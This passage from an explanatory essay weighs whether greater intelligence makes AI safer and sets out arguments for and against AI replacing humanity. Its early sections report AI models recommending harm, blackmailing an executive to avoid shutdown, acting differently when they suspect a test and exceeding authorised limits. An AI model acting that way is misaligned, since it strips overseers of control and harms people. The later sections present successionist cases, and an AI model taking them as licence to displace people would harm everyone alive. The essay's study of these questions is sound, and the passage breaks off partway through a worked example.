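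These experiments count against the idea that a clever system will keep good values because it can see that they are right. GPT-4o started recommending harm without becoming less intelligent. But the experiments also suggest that a model's values are connected. If learning to behave badly in one area makes a model worse in many others, good behavior may spread in the same way, which would make a developer's job easier.

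### Mistakes with and without a purpose

More capable AI systems will still make mistakes, and it matters whether those mistakes are consistent. An AI that wanted power would keep going wrong in the same direction, while a confused one would go wrong differently each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) investigates which kind of mistake is more common.

They gave models the same task many times and split the errors into two parts. *Bias* is how far the answers are from the correct one on average, and *variance* is how widely they scatter around their own average. In the simplest version,

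average squared error = bias² + variance

and a model's *incoherence* is the share of the total that comes from variance. A clock that is always ten minutes fast has an incoherence of 0. A clock that is right on average but is ten minutes fast half the time and ten minutes slow the other half has an incoherence of 1, though its typical error is just as large.

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of greater ability varied between experiments, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

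This is some comfort to anyone worried about a takeover, because a plan with many steps is hard to carry out at random. However, a model can become more incoherent without becoming less purposeful in absolute terms. If bias² falls from 80 to 10 and variance from 20 to 10, incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, even though both kinds of error have shrunk. Averaging the answers of many copies would also reduce variance but not bias, so a group of AIs could be much more consistent than any one of them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a common aim for days.

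### Newer models from the same companies

Anthropic has reported clear improvement in conduct across its successive models, which gives some idea of the trend in practice. In a 2025 experiment, *Agentic Misalignment*, it gave models control of a fictional company's email account. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs in one version of the test, and models from several other companies did so nearly as often. Anthropic has since reported that its newer models, starting with Claude Haiku 4.5 in late 2025, no longer resort to blackmail in this test.

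This improvement came while Claude was becoming much more capable, so greater ability didn't prevent better conduct. It's less clear how far the result extends beyond the test. Anthropic knew about the blackmail problem and could train against it, and it was evaluating its own models. A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it thought it was being tested.

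In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic described the model as the best-aligned it had released, but thought it probably also posed the greatest risk from misalignment. Both can be true, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves, and people trust it with more. If misconduct became ten times rarer while the typical damage grew a hundredfold, the expected harm would be ten times larger.

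A newer model doesn't automatically behave well enough to release, even when its developer has a lot of experience in safety training. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorized to do.

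This doesn't prove that GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessors. There are no comparable figures for the earlier models, and OpenAI may have become stricter or improved its tests. The company's testing also found the problem before the release, as intended.

### What people expect of a clever machine

Most people who use AI don't read studies of its conduct, so their trust depends partly on what they assume about it. Myers and Everett tested these assumptions in nine experiments with 3,895 people in Britain. In a typical experiment, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Each started with very low intelligence, which a breakthrough in machine learning (for OmegaAI) or medicine (for Tom) raised to a superhuman level. Participants rated OmegaAI or Tom before and after the change on a scale from 1 to 7.

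In one experiment, researchers told 362 participants to think of intelligence only in the instrumental sense. The participants expected the more intelligent agent to understand morality much better, by about 2.4 points for both Tom and OmegaAI. They also expected it to *care* more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair, by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI.

People therefore inferred greater trustworthiness from greater intelligence, which is unjustified if the orthogonality thesis is true. Their trust in OmegaAI rose by about two points, while their trust in Tom, the human, hardly changed. In another experiment, 365 participants expected greater intelligence to make both agents more trustworthy but also more dangerous.

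Part of this inference seems reasonable. OmegaAI started with very low intelligence, and it is hard to imagine such a simple system caring about anything. Participants might also have assumed that anyone able to build a superhuman AI would take care to make it decent. Myers and Everett accept that people's expectations may be roughly right about today's models, but for the wrong reason. If good conduct comes from safety training, people who credit it to intelligence will keep trusting clever models even when a company has done too little of that training, or when someone has removed its effects from a model anyone can download.

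### Separating intelligence from training

The same problem makes it hard to infer a trend from current models. Companies usually give their most capable models the most safety training, so better conduct in those models could come from the training, from the intelligence or from both. Worse conduct could also come from training, because companies train their models hard to complete long tasks by themselves, and this could teach a model to ignore limits that get in its way, however intelligent it is.

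A fairer test would give models of very different ability exactly the same training in good conduct and put them in the same tempting situations. The results would still be hard to interpret, because a weak model may fail to blackmail anyone only because it doesn't recognize the opportunity, and a strong one may refrain because it detects the test. The experiments on GPT-4o avoid some of these difficulties by comparing different versions of one model. They show that conduct can change a great deal without a change in intelligence, but they can't show how a large increase in intelligence would affect it.

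No AI tested so far is more capable than people across the board, and the human studies cover only the ordinary range of human ability. The results above are therefore consistent both with the view that moral truth becomes irresistible only to a mind far beyond ours and with the view that such a mind would be just as likely to want paperclips. We can learn more from these results about an AI with a small advantage over people, because it would probably be much more like today's systems. At that level, nothing found so far suggests that intelligence alone would make an AI safe.

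## The case for letting a superior AI replace humanity

Most people who believe an AI could overpower humanity want to prevent that. Successionists think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to take our place. Few of them propose killing anyone. They more often imagine that people will hand over power willingly or die out gradually, and some would count humans who had merged with machines as our successors. They disagree about why succession would be good, so an AI that would be a good successor according to one of their arguments could be a terrible one according to another.

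### Children of the mind

The roboticist Hans Moravec presented intelligent machines as our descendants in *Mind Children* (1988). Genes once carried almost everything that one generation passed on to the next. People now also pass on culture, which they keep in their brains, in libraries and increasingly in computers. Moravec expected machines eventually to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without our help. Culture could then develop without human bodies, "passing instead directly from generation to generation of ever more capable intelligent machinery".

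He called this a "genetic takeover", but he didn't think of the machines as invaders. In a 1995 *Wired* article, quoted in Elon University's archive of old predictions, he suggested building "new children who are properly suited for the new conditions. Robot children." Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports a similar argument from a researcher at a major AI company. He said that because companies have trained AIs on human writing, the human spirit will in some sense live on even if humans don't.

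Comparing AI to our children helps explain how someone could welcome replacement without disliking people. Every generation dies and leaves the world to another, and we don't usually call that a catastrophe. Many parents hope their children will surpass them. But they also hope their children will be decent, and the comparison alone gives no reason to expect decency from machines.

### Inevitable and good

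Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is among the most distinguished scientists to defend succession. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that it will happen for four reasons: humanity has no single government and no agreement about how to run the world, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that power will pass to AI or to AI-enhanced humans.

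Grace's comparisons with elephants and Mensa cast doubt on the last step. But even a perfect argument of this kind would show only what will happen, not whether we should welcome it. A town that is certain to flood should move its hospital to higher ground, but it has no reason to be proud of the flood. Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. Yet in the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) moves directly from inevitability to approval, writing that if AI is the inevitable next step in the universe's development, it should be "embraced with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

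Sutton has other reasons for taking pride in creating AI. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he thinks that building an intelligent one would be a great success for science. He also asks us to take the point of view of the universe, where dust became stars, stars made planets and planets gave rise to life. Living things, including people, reproduce without understanding how they work, whereas AIs could understand the AIs they design. Sutton ranks this shift to design among the four great stages of the universe.

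Others accept only one of the two claims. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a big AI company who thought that superintelligence would inevitably rule humanity but said it was "not my preferred outcome". The philosopher Derek Shiller thinks replacement would be good but says we would have to choose it.

Sutton thinks it is up to us whether to regard AIs as our offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that we would still be alarmed if we learned the next generation would be Nazis. If he is right, seeing AIs as our offspring isn't enough reason to welcome them as successors. Sutton doubted that there are universal values we could all agree to teach them, but he said that any change should be voluntary.

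That condition is hard to reconcile with some of his other statements. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist succession. He may expect the change to be gentle. Clark (2023) reports in *Import AI 340* that Sutton thought humanity could have a "comfortable retirement" if we managed the transition carefully.

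Sutton has also made a moral argument. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. Unlike the argument from inevitability, this one requires AIs to have moral status. It supports giving AIs some freedom, and perhaps a share of the world, but not replacing humanity, because people can free slaves without giving them everything or ceasing to exist.

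### The worth of greater minds

Another view is that a sufficiently great mind is worth creating for its own sake, whatever happens to us. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis called such minds "artilects", short for "artificial intellects". In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted a conflict between "Cosmists", who want to build artilects, and "Terrans", who think the danger to humanity is too great. Cosmists believe that creating something godlike matters far more than the survival of one species on one planet. De Garis sided with them on balance, though he feared that the war would kill billions of people.

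De Garis thought artilects might care about us as little as we care about insects. So his argument has to treat enormous intelligence as valuable even in a mind that behaves badly.

In a *Wired* report that the Center for Genetics and Society republished in part, the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella says the moral aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and wise that you would gladly let it, rather than people, decide where life goes next. This makes it almost true by definition that you should welcome a worthy successor. It is harder to say what, beyond intelligence, would make an AI worthy, and to find out whether a particular AI has it.

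In a talk that Vox describes, Faggella suggests that perhaps nothing in the universe is rarer or more precious than the ability to have experiences and to matter morally. He compares it to a flame, with humanity as the torch that carries it for now. He thinks we should consider letting AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have kinds of bliss that we can't imagine. He considers a morality tied forever to "23 chromosomes" too narrow. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, writes that Faggella also speaks of "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life, and of a duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

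If an AI without conscious experience replaced us, this flame would go out, however intelligent the AI was. Faggella's case therefore depends on a claim about machine consciousness that de Garis's doesn't require.

### Shiller's argument

The most careful case for replacement that a philosopher has published is probably Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, which appeared in the journal *Bioethics*. In steps, it goes like this:

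1. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to make them without human vices and frailties, so their lives could be significantly better than ours.
3. Resources are finite, and the same land, energy and materials would produce more well-being if we spent them on artificial creatures.
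4. If we can make the lives of later generations much better, and we would lose comparatively little by it, we should do it, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could die out at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.
6. So once we can create such creatures, we should engineer our own extinction and use our resources to create and sustain them.

Shiller rules out force and suicide as ways to replace humanity. He imagines each generation having fewer children than the last, or a generation whose children are all artificial. He claims that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing", but he does not claim we are obliged to do it. He allows that people might have a right to go on having human children, and that we might do nothing wrong by refusing to be replaced.

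Shiller spends the most effort on premise 4, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. Suppose a country gets rich from pollution that will ruin the climate in two centuries. Its choice of energy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer later would never have existed if the country had stayed clean. If their lives are worth living, the pollution leaves none of them worse off. Yet most of us think the pollution is wrong. Shiller concludes that we have a duty not to make the future much worse for a small gain, even when no particular person would be worse off.

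He then argues that if we must not make the future worse, we should also make it better when that takes little sacrifice. When our choice determines who will exist, we can only choose between a future with more well-being and one with less, because we can't raise or lower any particular person's well-being. A duty to avoid the worse future then looks the same as a duty to choose the better one. He adds that nearly every major policy both helps and harms later generations, so if only the harm counted, we could hardly do anything.

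This is a good argument for giving weight to benefits, but it doesn't settle how much of our own loss counts as "comparatively low". Shiller says the last humans needn't be lonely, because they would have one another and their artificial progeny. That might be true of people who had chosen to be the last, but others might mind being the last a great deal, even if they were comfortable.

The first premise assumes that machines can have experiences. Shiller gives a short argument for this but doesn't try to prove it. Machines increasingly reproduce the functions of neurons, and with enough artificial neurons in the right arrangement we could build creatures that act just as we do. We already infer that other animals have experiences partly from their behaviour and the processes behind it, so we would be under pressure to infer the same about these machines.

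His reason for premise 2 is that evolution shaped human bodies and minds for survival, not for well-being. We inherited ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy, and a designer could leave them out. This fits the orthogonality thesis, which allows minds with good goals as well as bad ones. But "comparatively easy" looks optimistic after the tests that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

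Shiller argues that even if struggle and imperfection make life valuable, designers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections are good for them, including doomed love affairs. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery. He doubts we could perfect humans instead, because repairing a body that nobody designed for repair is harder than building a new one. Even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. If variety is valuable, he thinks artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and we could also keep a few small human communities.

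He admits that readers may see the conclusion as proof that one of his assumptions is false, but he thinks they should then say which one. He also finds a stronger thesis about as plausible: that we should replace all animal life on Earth, which would end the suffering of wild animals.

His argument does not support an AI seizing power by force, because existing people would lose a great deal. It also does not support stepping aside for whichever AI companies build, unless we have good reason to think its life would go well.

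### A sum that favours replacement

Shiller doesn't commit to a theory of why future well-being matters. The simplest theory that fits his point about resources is that we should maximize total well-being. Suppose, for example, that an island has 1,000 units of resources to support either humans or AIs, and we measure well-being on a scale where 0 means a life no better than nothing.

| | Humans | AIs |
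|---|---|---|
| Resources each one needs | 1 unit | 0.1 units |
| Number the island can support | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Well-being of each per year | 10 | 12 |
| Total well-being per year | 10,000 | 120,000 |

The AIs' total well-being is twelve times the humans'. Almost all of the difference comes from their low use of resources, which multiplies the total by 10, while their better lives multiply it by only 1.2. If each AI had only a fifth of a human's well-being, the AIs' total would be 20,000, still twice the humans'. Shiller's thesis would not support replacing humans in that case, because it requires the artificial lives to be significantly better.

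The efficiency is an assumption about future technology. A human body runs on about 100 watts, and a single advanced AI chip uses several times that, though the farms, homes and transport that people need also use energy. Nobody knows how much hardware an artificial person with a rich inner life would need.

All the AI figures also assume that the AIs feel something. If they don't, their total is zero. If we are unsure, we can multiply their total by the probability that they do. On these numbers, replacement has the higher expected total whenever that probability is above about 8%. If AIs needed as many resources as people, their total would be at most 12,000, and the probability would have to be above 83%. Efficiency also makes the result much less sensitive to doubts about machine consciousness.

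Harm to people now living hardly matters in such a sum. Every year of waiting loses 110,000 units, so maximising the total would mean replacing everyone at once, by force if necessary. Shiller avoids this conclusion because his principle applies only when the harm to us is small, a condition that isn't part of the sum. Keeping 10 of the 1,000 humans, though, would lower the total by less than 1%.

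### The charge of species bias

According to Vox, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk disagreed with his view that we should let digital minds take over. Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Philosophers use the word mainly about our treatment of animals, and they intend the comparison with racism and sexism.

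The charge is powerful in some cases. If a machine had friends, feared death and suffered as much as you do, it would be hard to explain why being made of silicon is a better reason to ignore its pain than skin colour is to ignore a person's. Shiller likewise warns that attachment to their own kind has often led people to favour their sex, race or subculture unfairly.

However, avoiding this bias requires only that we give equal weight to equal interests, including those of the eight billion people alive. To justify replacing them, Page would also need to argue that the AIs are more numerous, have better lives or matter more because they are cleverer. And if the machine has no experiences, ignoring its "pain" isn't a bias.

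A related argument makes the same charge against people who want to delay AI. They often reason that the future could contain an astronomical number of happy lives, so even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than getting new technology a few years sooner. This reasoning holds for an asteroid, which could leave nothing behind, but an AI that wiped us out might build its own civilization. From an impartial point of view, the long-term future would then lose most of its value only if the AI's civilization was worth much less than ours, and people who assume this without a reason may just be favoring their own species.

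People who make this argument accept that the deaths of everyone alive would be terrible. But delay could also harm people alive now, since some will die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured. Someone who considers only people alive now and expects AI to be fairly safe might therefore prefer to develop it faster.

The argument succeeds only if an AI civilization would be worth about as much as ours or more. Suppose our future would contain a trillion good lives and the AIs' would be worth 99.9% as much. The shortfall would equal a billion lives, which could still justify a delay. Defenders say we know too little to expect a shortfall, because the AI civilization could just as well be far better than ours. Opponents can answer that we at least know humans have experiences. A utilitarian could therefore argue for delay, but would have to make a case about what AIs will be like rather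 than take humanity's value for granted.

### What an AI would need to qualify

Applying these arguments to two imaginary machines shows how they differ. One is a superintelligence that wants only paperclips and feels nothing. The other is conscious, kind and very happy, uses few resources, and is no smarter than an ordinary person.

| Reason for replacement | Unfeeling paperclip-maker | Happy machine of ordinary intelligence |
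|---|---|---|
| The most intelligent things will inevitably take over | Qualifies | Doesn't qualify |
| AIs are our offspring | Qualifies, if descent is enough | Qualifies, if descent is enough |
| Great intelligence is valuable in itself | Qualifies | Doesn't qualify |
| A worthy successor should guide life's future | Doesn't qualify | Probably not wise enough |
| Better lives from the same resources | Doesn't qualify | Qualifies |
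| We shouldn't favour our own species | Has no interests to weigh | Deserves equal concern, but not our place |

Only the argument from inevitability and the belief in the intrinsic worth of intelligence apply to a machine because it is intelligent. Shiller's argument doesn't require superintelligence, except perhaps to help design the successors. It requires them to be good mainly because cruel creatures would make one another miserable. Faggella requires the most of a successor, which must be powerful, wise and capable of valuable experience.

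People who hold several of these views can easily switch between them. They may predict superintelligence, which is a claim about ability, and then praise the bliss our successors will enjoy, which is a claim about experience. The paperclip-maker is superintelligent but does not experience that bliss.

### How the view has spread

Vox traces the recent growth of successionism to the technology industry. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 and urges people to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate." The investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile. These endorsements are weak evidence that people support replacing humanity,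 because many may like the movement's attitude to regulation and technology without wanting humans to disappear.

Faggella hosts a podcast that asks guests what a worthy successor should be like. The economist Robin Hanson appears in its sixteenth episode, *A Successor Must be Adaptive*. In 2025 Faggella held a symposium on the subject in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. About 100 people attended, according to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (2025) in Today's General Counsel. That September he held another at the New York Academy of Sciences, where Vox's reporter met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence the US government's AI policy.

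On 5 October 2026, Musk, whom Page had once accused of favouring humans, posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a program that starts a computer's main system and then has no further function. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers, including the AI researcher Gary Marcus, took this to mean that machines should replace us. Musk didn't say in that sentence what should happen to the bootloader afterwards.

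The word "successionism" covers only some of the people who hope that humanity as we know it will end. Torres argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that many in Silicon Valley reject successionism because they want to *become* the posthumans, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Vox found the same division at the New York symposium, where one biologist was excited about merging humans with AI but expected only a select group to make it through.

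Others would give AI control without wanting humans to disappear. *Being Against Handoverism*, a blog post by thezvi, uses "handoverism" for plans to let AIs take charge. It opposes such plans but argues that AI companies have no better plan, apart from not building superintelligence. It also quotes an Axios report that executives at other companies were criticizing a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the executives were describing a competitor. Someone could hold this view because they expect a wise AI to look after people better than people do.

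Vox says successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential, while Shapiro, a former believer, calls its supporters a "growing, but still small, chorus". Both could be right, since a small group can have a lot of influence if its members work at the companies building AI. Faggella seems to think most people disagree with him. When the former congressman Brad Carson told the New York symposium that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella said Carson was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

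## The case against replacement, even by a superior AI

Shiller's case for replacement depends on how good artificial lives would be. The phrase "superior AI" suggests a simpler idea, that a being with a much better mind matters more than we do, which conflicts with how we treat one another. A doctor with two dying patients and one dose of a drug doesn't choose between them by intelligence, and killing a slow learner is as serious a crime as killing a professor. If a being's moral claims grew steadily with its intelligence, the professor's life would be worth more, which hardly anyone believes.

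Yet most people think a person matters more than a sheep, and the obvious difference is mental. Anyone who holds both views has to explain why mental ability matters between species but not among people.

### Whether a cleverer being counts for more

The philosopher Allen Buchanan defends the usual explanation in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He treats being a person as a threshold. On the Kantian account he prefers, a person is a being that can act for reasons, hold others to account and be held to account. Anyone who can do this at all has the full moral status of a person, and doing it better does not raise that status. Similarly, a racing driver has no more right to use the road than someone who barely passed the driving test. Buchanan infers that making a person cleverer would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being".

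This account doesn't easily explain the moral status of newborn babies and people with very severe cognitive disabilities, who can't hold anyone to account. Most of us think killing them is as wrong as killing anyone else. If that's right, a human can have full moral status without being able to reason well, which makes it harder to believe that reasoning better would give an AI a higher status.

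A threshold may also have others above it, as Agar points out in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (2012). A language school may sort its Spanish students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Two students can differ a good deal and both belong in the intermediate class, but a large enough improvement will move a student up. Following the philosopher Thomas Douglas, Agar calls such thresholds *weak*. Above a *strong* threshold, no improvement makes a difference. If personhood is a weak threshold, all humans who can reason might have equal moral status, and there could still be "post-persons" far above us who count for more.

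Comparing humans with one another therefore counts against a sliding scale of moral status, but it doesn't show which kind of threshold is right. It also makes higher status unlikely for an AI with only a small advantage over humans. An ordinary adult and a genius have the same moral status, so it would be surprising if another gap of about that size made a difference.

Agar argues for a higher level of moral status from the three we already know: rocks, which don't count at all; animals such as sheep, which can suffer; and persons. Practical reasoning, like mathematics, has no known upper limit, so he thinks it unlikely that the levels stop with us. He admits that nobody can describe the next level, but he thinks we should expect this, because anyone who really understood the higher kind of reasoning could do it, at least haltingly, and would already be a post-person. We would have to trust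 cleverer beings about it, as Agar trusts better mathematicians that 0.999… equals 1.

Three levels are not much evidence, and each step up from the rocks adds something new. Sheep have experiences, and people can also act for reasons, but a superintelligence might only do more of what we already do. It's also riskier to trust an AI about whether it outranks us than to trust a mathematician about decimals, because the AI could gain a lot from the answer. Agar asks us to defer only to sincere superior beings, but if the orthogonality thesis is true, an AI could be brilliant without being sincere.

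If enhanced humans in the next century spoke a dozen languages, hardly ever deceived themselves, and reasoned about right and wrong as well under stress as at leisure, they might regard us much as we regard dogs. They could defend this with the same kind of reasons people use to rank themselves above animals. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* argues that anyone who bases moral status on respect for persons is committed to giving radically enhanced persons a higher status. Buchanan thinks such beings would be more admirable than us but would not count for more morally. We admire saints in this way, without thinking they have a right to take a less virtuous person's kidney.

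Another option is to give up levels and say that every being that can feel matters in its own right, though some have more at stake than others. In a much-discussed example, four people and a dog are in a lifeboat that will sink unless one of them goes overboard. Most people would sacrifice the dog, and they can justify this by saying that a dog loses less by dying than a person does. On this view, intelligence doesn't in itself make a being more important, but it might still be right to sacrifice a human to save an AI. An AI that could look forward to ten thousand happy years might have more to lose than any human, though an AI with a backup copy elsewhere might lose almost nothing.

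### Higher status and a right to our place

Higher moral status wouldn't by itself entitle an AI to replace us. Agar relies on the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who thinks that people's protection from being sacrificed comes in degrees. It may be right to sacrifice a few power-plant workers to stop a reactor from destroying a town. If so, saving enough lives can justify killing an innocent person, and it would take more lives to justify killing someone of higher status. This would give the AI priority in an emergency, but not a right to everything we have. Most people would rescue a child from a fire before an elephant, but they would still object to removing the last elephants from the savanna so that more children could live there.

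*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* considers a larger claim, that beings capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might be entitled to set up institutions in which we couldn't take part. Adults already run political systems in which children can't vote and which some people with cognitive disabilities can't understand. Being excluded would be a serious loss, but the claim doesn't justify displacing us, since children who can't vote still have a right to live and to have a home.

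Agar fears that post-persons could rightly do much more to us. Even when there is no emergency, people eat animals and carry out lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. If post-persons stood to us as we stand to monkeys, they might be entitled to use us whenever they would benefit enough.

Agar considers two explanations for why we don't allow lethal experiments on a person, even when other people would benefit greatly. One is that our ability to reason protects us, in which case we would keep that protection if a cleverer being arrived. The other is that we are protected only because no one ranks above us, in which case we would lose that protection as soon as someone did. He prefers the second because it fits the way we use everything of lower status, from carrots to monkeys.

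That inference fails if lethal experiments on monkeys are wrong, because we then can't use them to show what post-persons would be permitted to do to us. The second explanation also implies, strangely, that a patient could suddenly lose the right to refuse a lethal experiment because engineers somewhere had finished building a machine, although nothing about the patient had changed.

Agar concludes that we should avoid creating post-persons, superior beings who might matter more than we do. He calls them "especially morally needy beings", whose needs would come before ours once they existed. He argues that since we have no duty to create them, we can avoid this problem by not doing so.

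Douglas replies in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012) that Agar considers only the people left behind. People often mistreat animals, but Agar assumes that post-persons would treat us justly, so post-persons might have to compensate us for any harm. Even without compensation, the value of their lives might outweigh the harm to ours. Douglas imagines a godlike observer of a world that has all the animals we know but no people. Adding people would make the other animals' lives worse, but many of the people would have fulfilling lives. Douglas doubts that it would be wrong to create people in that world.

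The observer in this example has nothing to lose, but we are in the animals' position. If the animals had the choice, it is hard to see what would be wrong with their deciding not to create people. Douglas also claims only that creating post-persons *could* be justified, and no one in his example dies out to make room for anyone else.

### Rights and consent

A more familiar objection to replacement is that people have rights. A surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor for organs that would save five patients. Similarly, an AI may not kill people, or take what they need to live, just because the world would then contain more happiness.

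A successionist can reply that rights can be overridden when enough is at stake, as in the case of the reactor. But the sacrifice in that case prevents deaths. Agar observes that we seem to permit sacrificing persons to prevent great harm to others, but not to bring others great benefits. Creating blissful AIs would bring a benefit rather than prevent a harm, since nobody suffers if they never exist. The successionist's reply would be stronger once the AIs existed, because they might then suffer or die without the resources we use. This is a reason to decide, before anyone creates such beings, how many the world can support.

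Rights are a much weaker objection to the kind of replacement that Shiller proposes, in which people stop having children, because nobody has a right to be conceived. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half as large as the last, and eight billion people would shrink to one in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Nobody would have to die early, and each generation could change its mind.

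It would matter a great deal whether people were choosing freely. A law against having children would violate their rights. Pressure could also be less obvious, for example if AIs outbid people for land and energy until few could afford a family. Or an AI might talk people out of having children. If it used sound arguments, the choice might still be theirs, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones.

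### Going extinct and being extinct

Whether a truly voluntary end would be bad depends on Torres's distinction between *going extinct* and *being extinct*, which resembles the difference between dying and being dead. Almost everyone agrees that going extinct would be terrible if it involved suffering and early death. According to *equivalence views*, nothing else about extinction is bad, because once everyone has gone there is nobody left to miss anything. Torres holds a qualified view of this kind and still thinks we have very strong reasons to prevent a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people.

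According to *further-loss views*, humanity's absence afterwards would also be bad. The world might lose future happiness, art, unfinished projects such as a complete theory of the universe, and the memory of everyone who ever lived. Derek Parfit thought that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99% of humanity, because only then would there be no later generations. He thought this difference was greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%.

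The two views give different verdicts on replacement by AI:

| How humanity ends, and what follows | Equivalence view | Further-loss view |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone, and the successors feel nothing | Terrible, because of the deaths | Even worse, because the future is lost too |
| AI kills everyone, and the successors flourish | Just as terrible | Terrible, though the later loss may be smaller |
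| People freely stop having children, and the successors feel nothing | Not bad | Very bad |
| People freely stop having children, and the successors flourish | Not bad | Depends on how much of what matters survives |

Some writers define "humanity" so broadly that an AI could count. Torres notes that Bostrom has used the word to mean "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include an AI that had killed us all. Two people can therefore agree that we must prevent human extinction even if one means our species and the other would accept a replacement.

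A third group, pro-extinctionists, thinks the world would be better without us, usually because of human suffering or the damage we do to nature. Most of them oppose killing anyone. They aren't necessarily successionists, because AIs might also suffer or do damage.

Even a peaceful end to humanity could be painful for the last generations. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we value depends on expecting other people to live after us. A scientist looking for a cure that might take a century would have little reason to continue if nobody would be alive to use it. AI successors that carried on some of this work might make the end easier to bear, but only for people who cared about those successors.

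### Loyalty to our own kind

Some people object to replacement because they are human and want humanity to continue. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this kind of loyalty in his posthumous 2006 essay "The Human Prejudice". Our values are human values, and he thought a human can reasonably help someone just because that person is human. He didn't claim that people are important to the universe, because he thought the universe has no point of view.

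Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who understand us well and conclude that this part of the universe would be better without us. He thought "Which side are you on?" was the right question to ask anyone who found the aliens' reasoning convincing and wanted to help them.

*Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (2016) considers the similar argument that we should resist radical changes to human nature because it is *ours*, even if it has no intrinsic value.

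The AI researcher Nina Panickssery argues against AI successors in particular. She agrees that a definition of moral value that required a biological body would be hard to justify. But she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her family to other people with similar traits. She would not have her relatives killed or sterilized to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she objects to treating humanity that way.

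She would accept very gradual change if each generation came from the last and approved of the next, as in our evolution from apes. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees, and take over the planet.

Successionists can call this species bias and add that a preference isn't justified just because it comes naturally. One of Panickssery's critics gives the example of an inborn desire to hurt opponents, which decent people try to suppress.

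Loyalty can still be reasonable within limits. Parents may spend their money on their own children while other children have less, but they may not steal another child's medicine. Loyalty to humanity could similarly justify refusing to build our replacements, but not tormenting conscious AIs. AIs could also be loyal to their own kind and ask one another Williams's question. Loyalty to humanity can therefore give people a reason to resist replacement without giving an AI any reason to spare them.

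### A different way of adding up well-being

A successionist who thinks that only well-being matters can dismiss appeals to rights, art and loyalty. Hong (2024) argues in *Group prioritarianism* that even someone with this view of value can reject replacement.

Hong supposes that the resources needed for one happy human could support ten AIs, each with a hundred times the human's well-being. The AIs would then be 1,000 times as efficient as humans at turning resources into well-being. Under a principle Hong calls *Beneficent Replacement*, swapping one happy human for ten such AIs always makes the world better. If the principle is true, we can repeat the swap until no humans remain, improving the world each time.

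Most theories that count only well-being support the principle, because each swap raises both total and average well-being. Even *prioritarianism*, which gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off, supports it, because the ten new lives still add more value than the one human life did.

Hong's solution is to give priority to worse-off *groups*. He adds up the well-being within each group, then applies a function *g* that rises more and more slowly:

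value of the world = *g*(AIs' total well-being) + *g*(humans' total well-being)

An extra unit of well-being therefore adds less value if the group already has a lot. Suppose there are 100 units of resources. Each produces 1 unit of well-being when it goes to humans and 1,000 when it goes to AIs. If *g* is the square root, as in Hong's main example, the results are:
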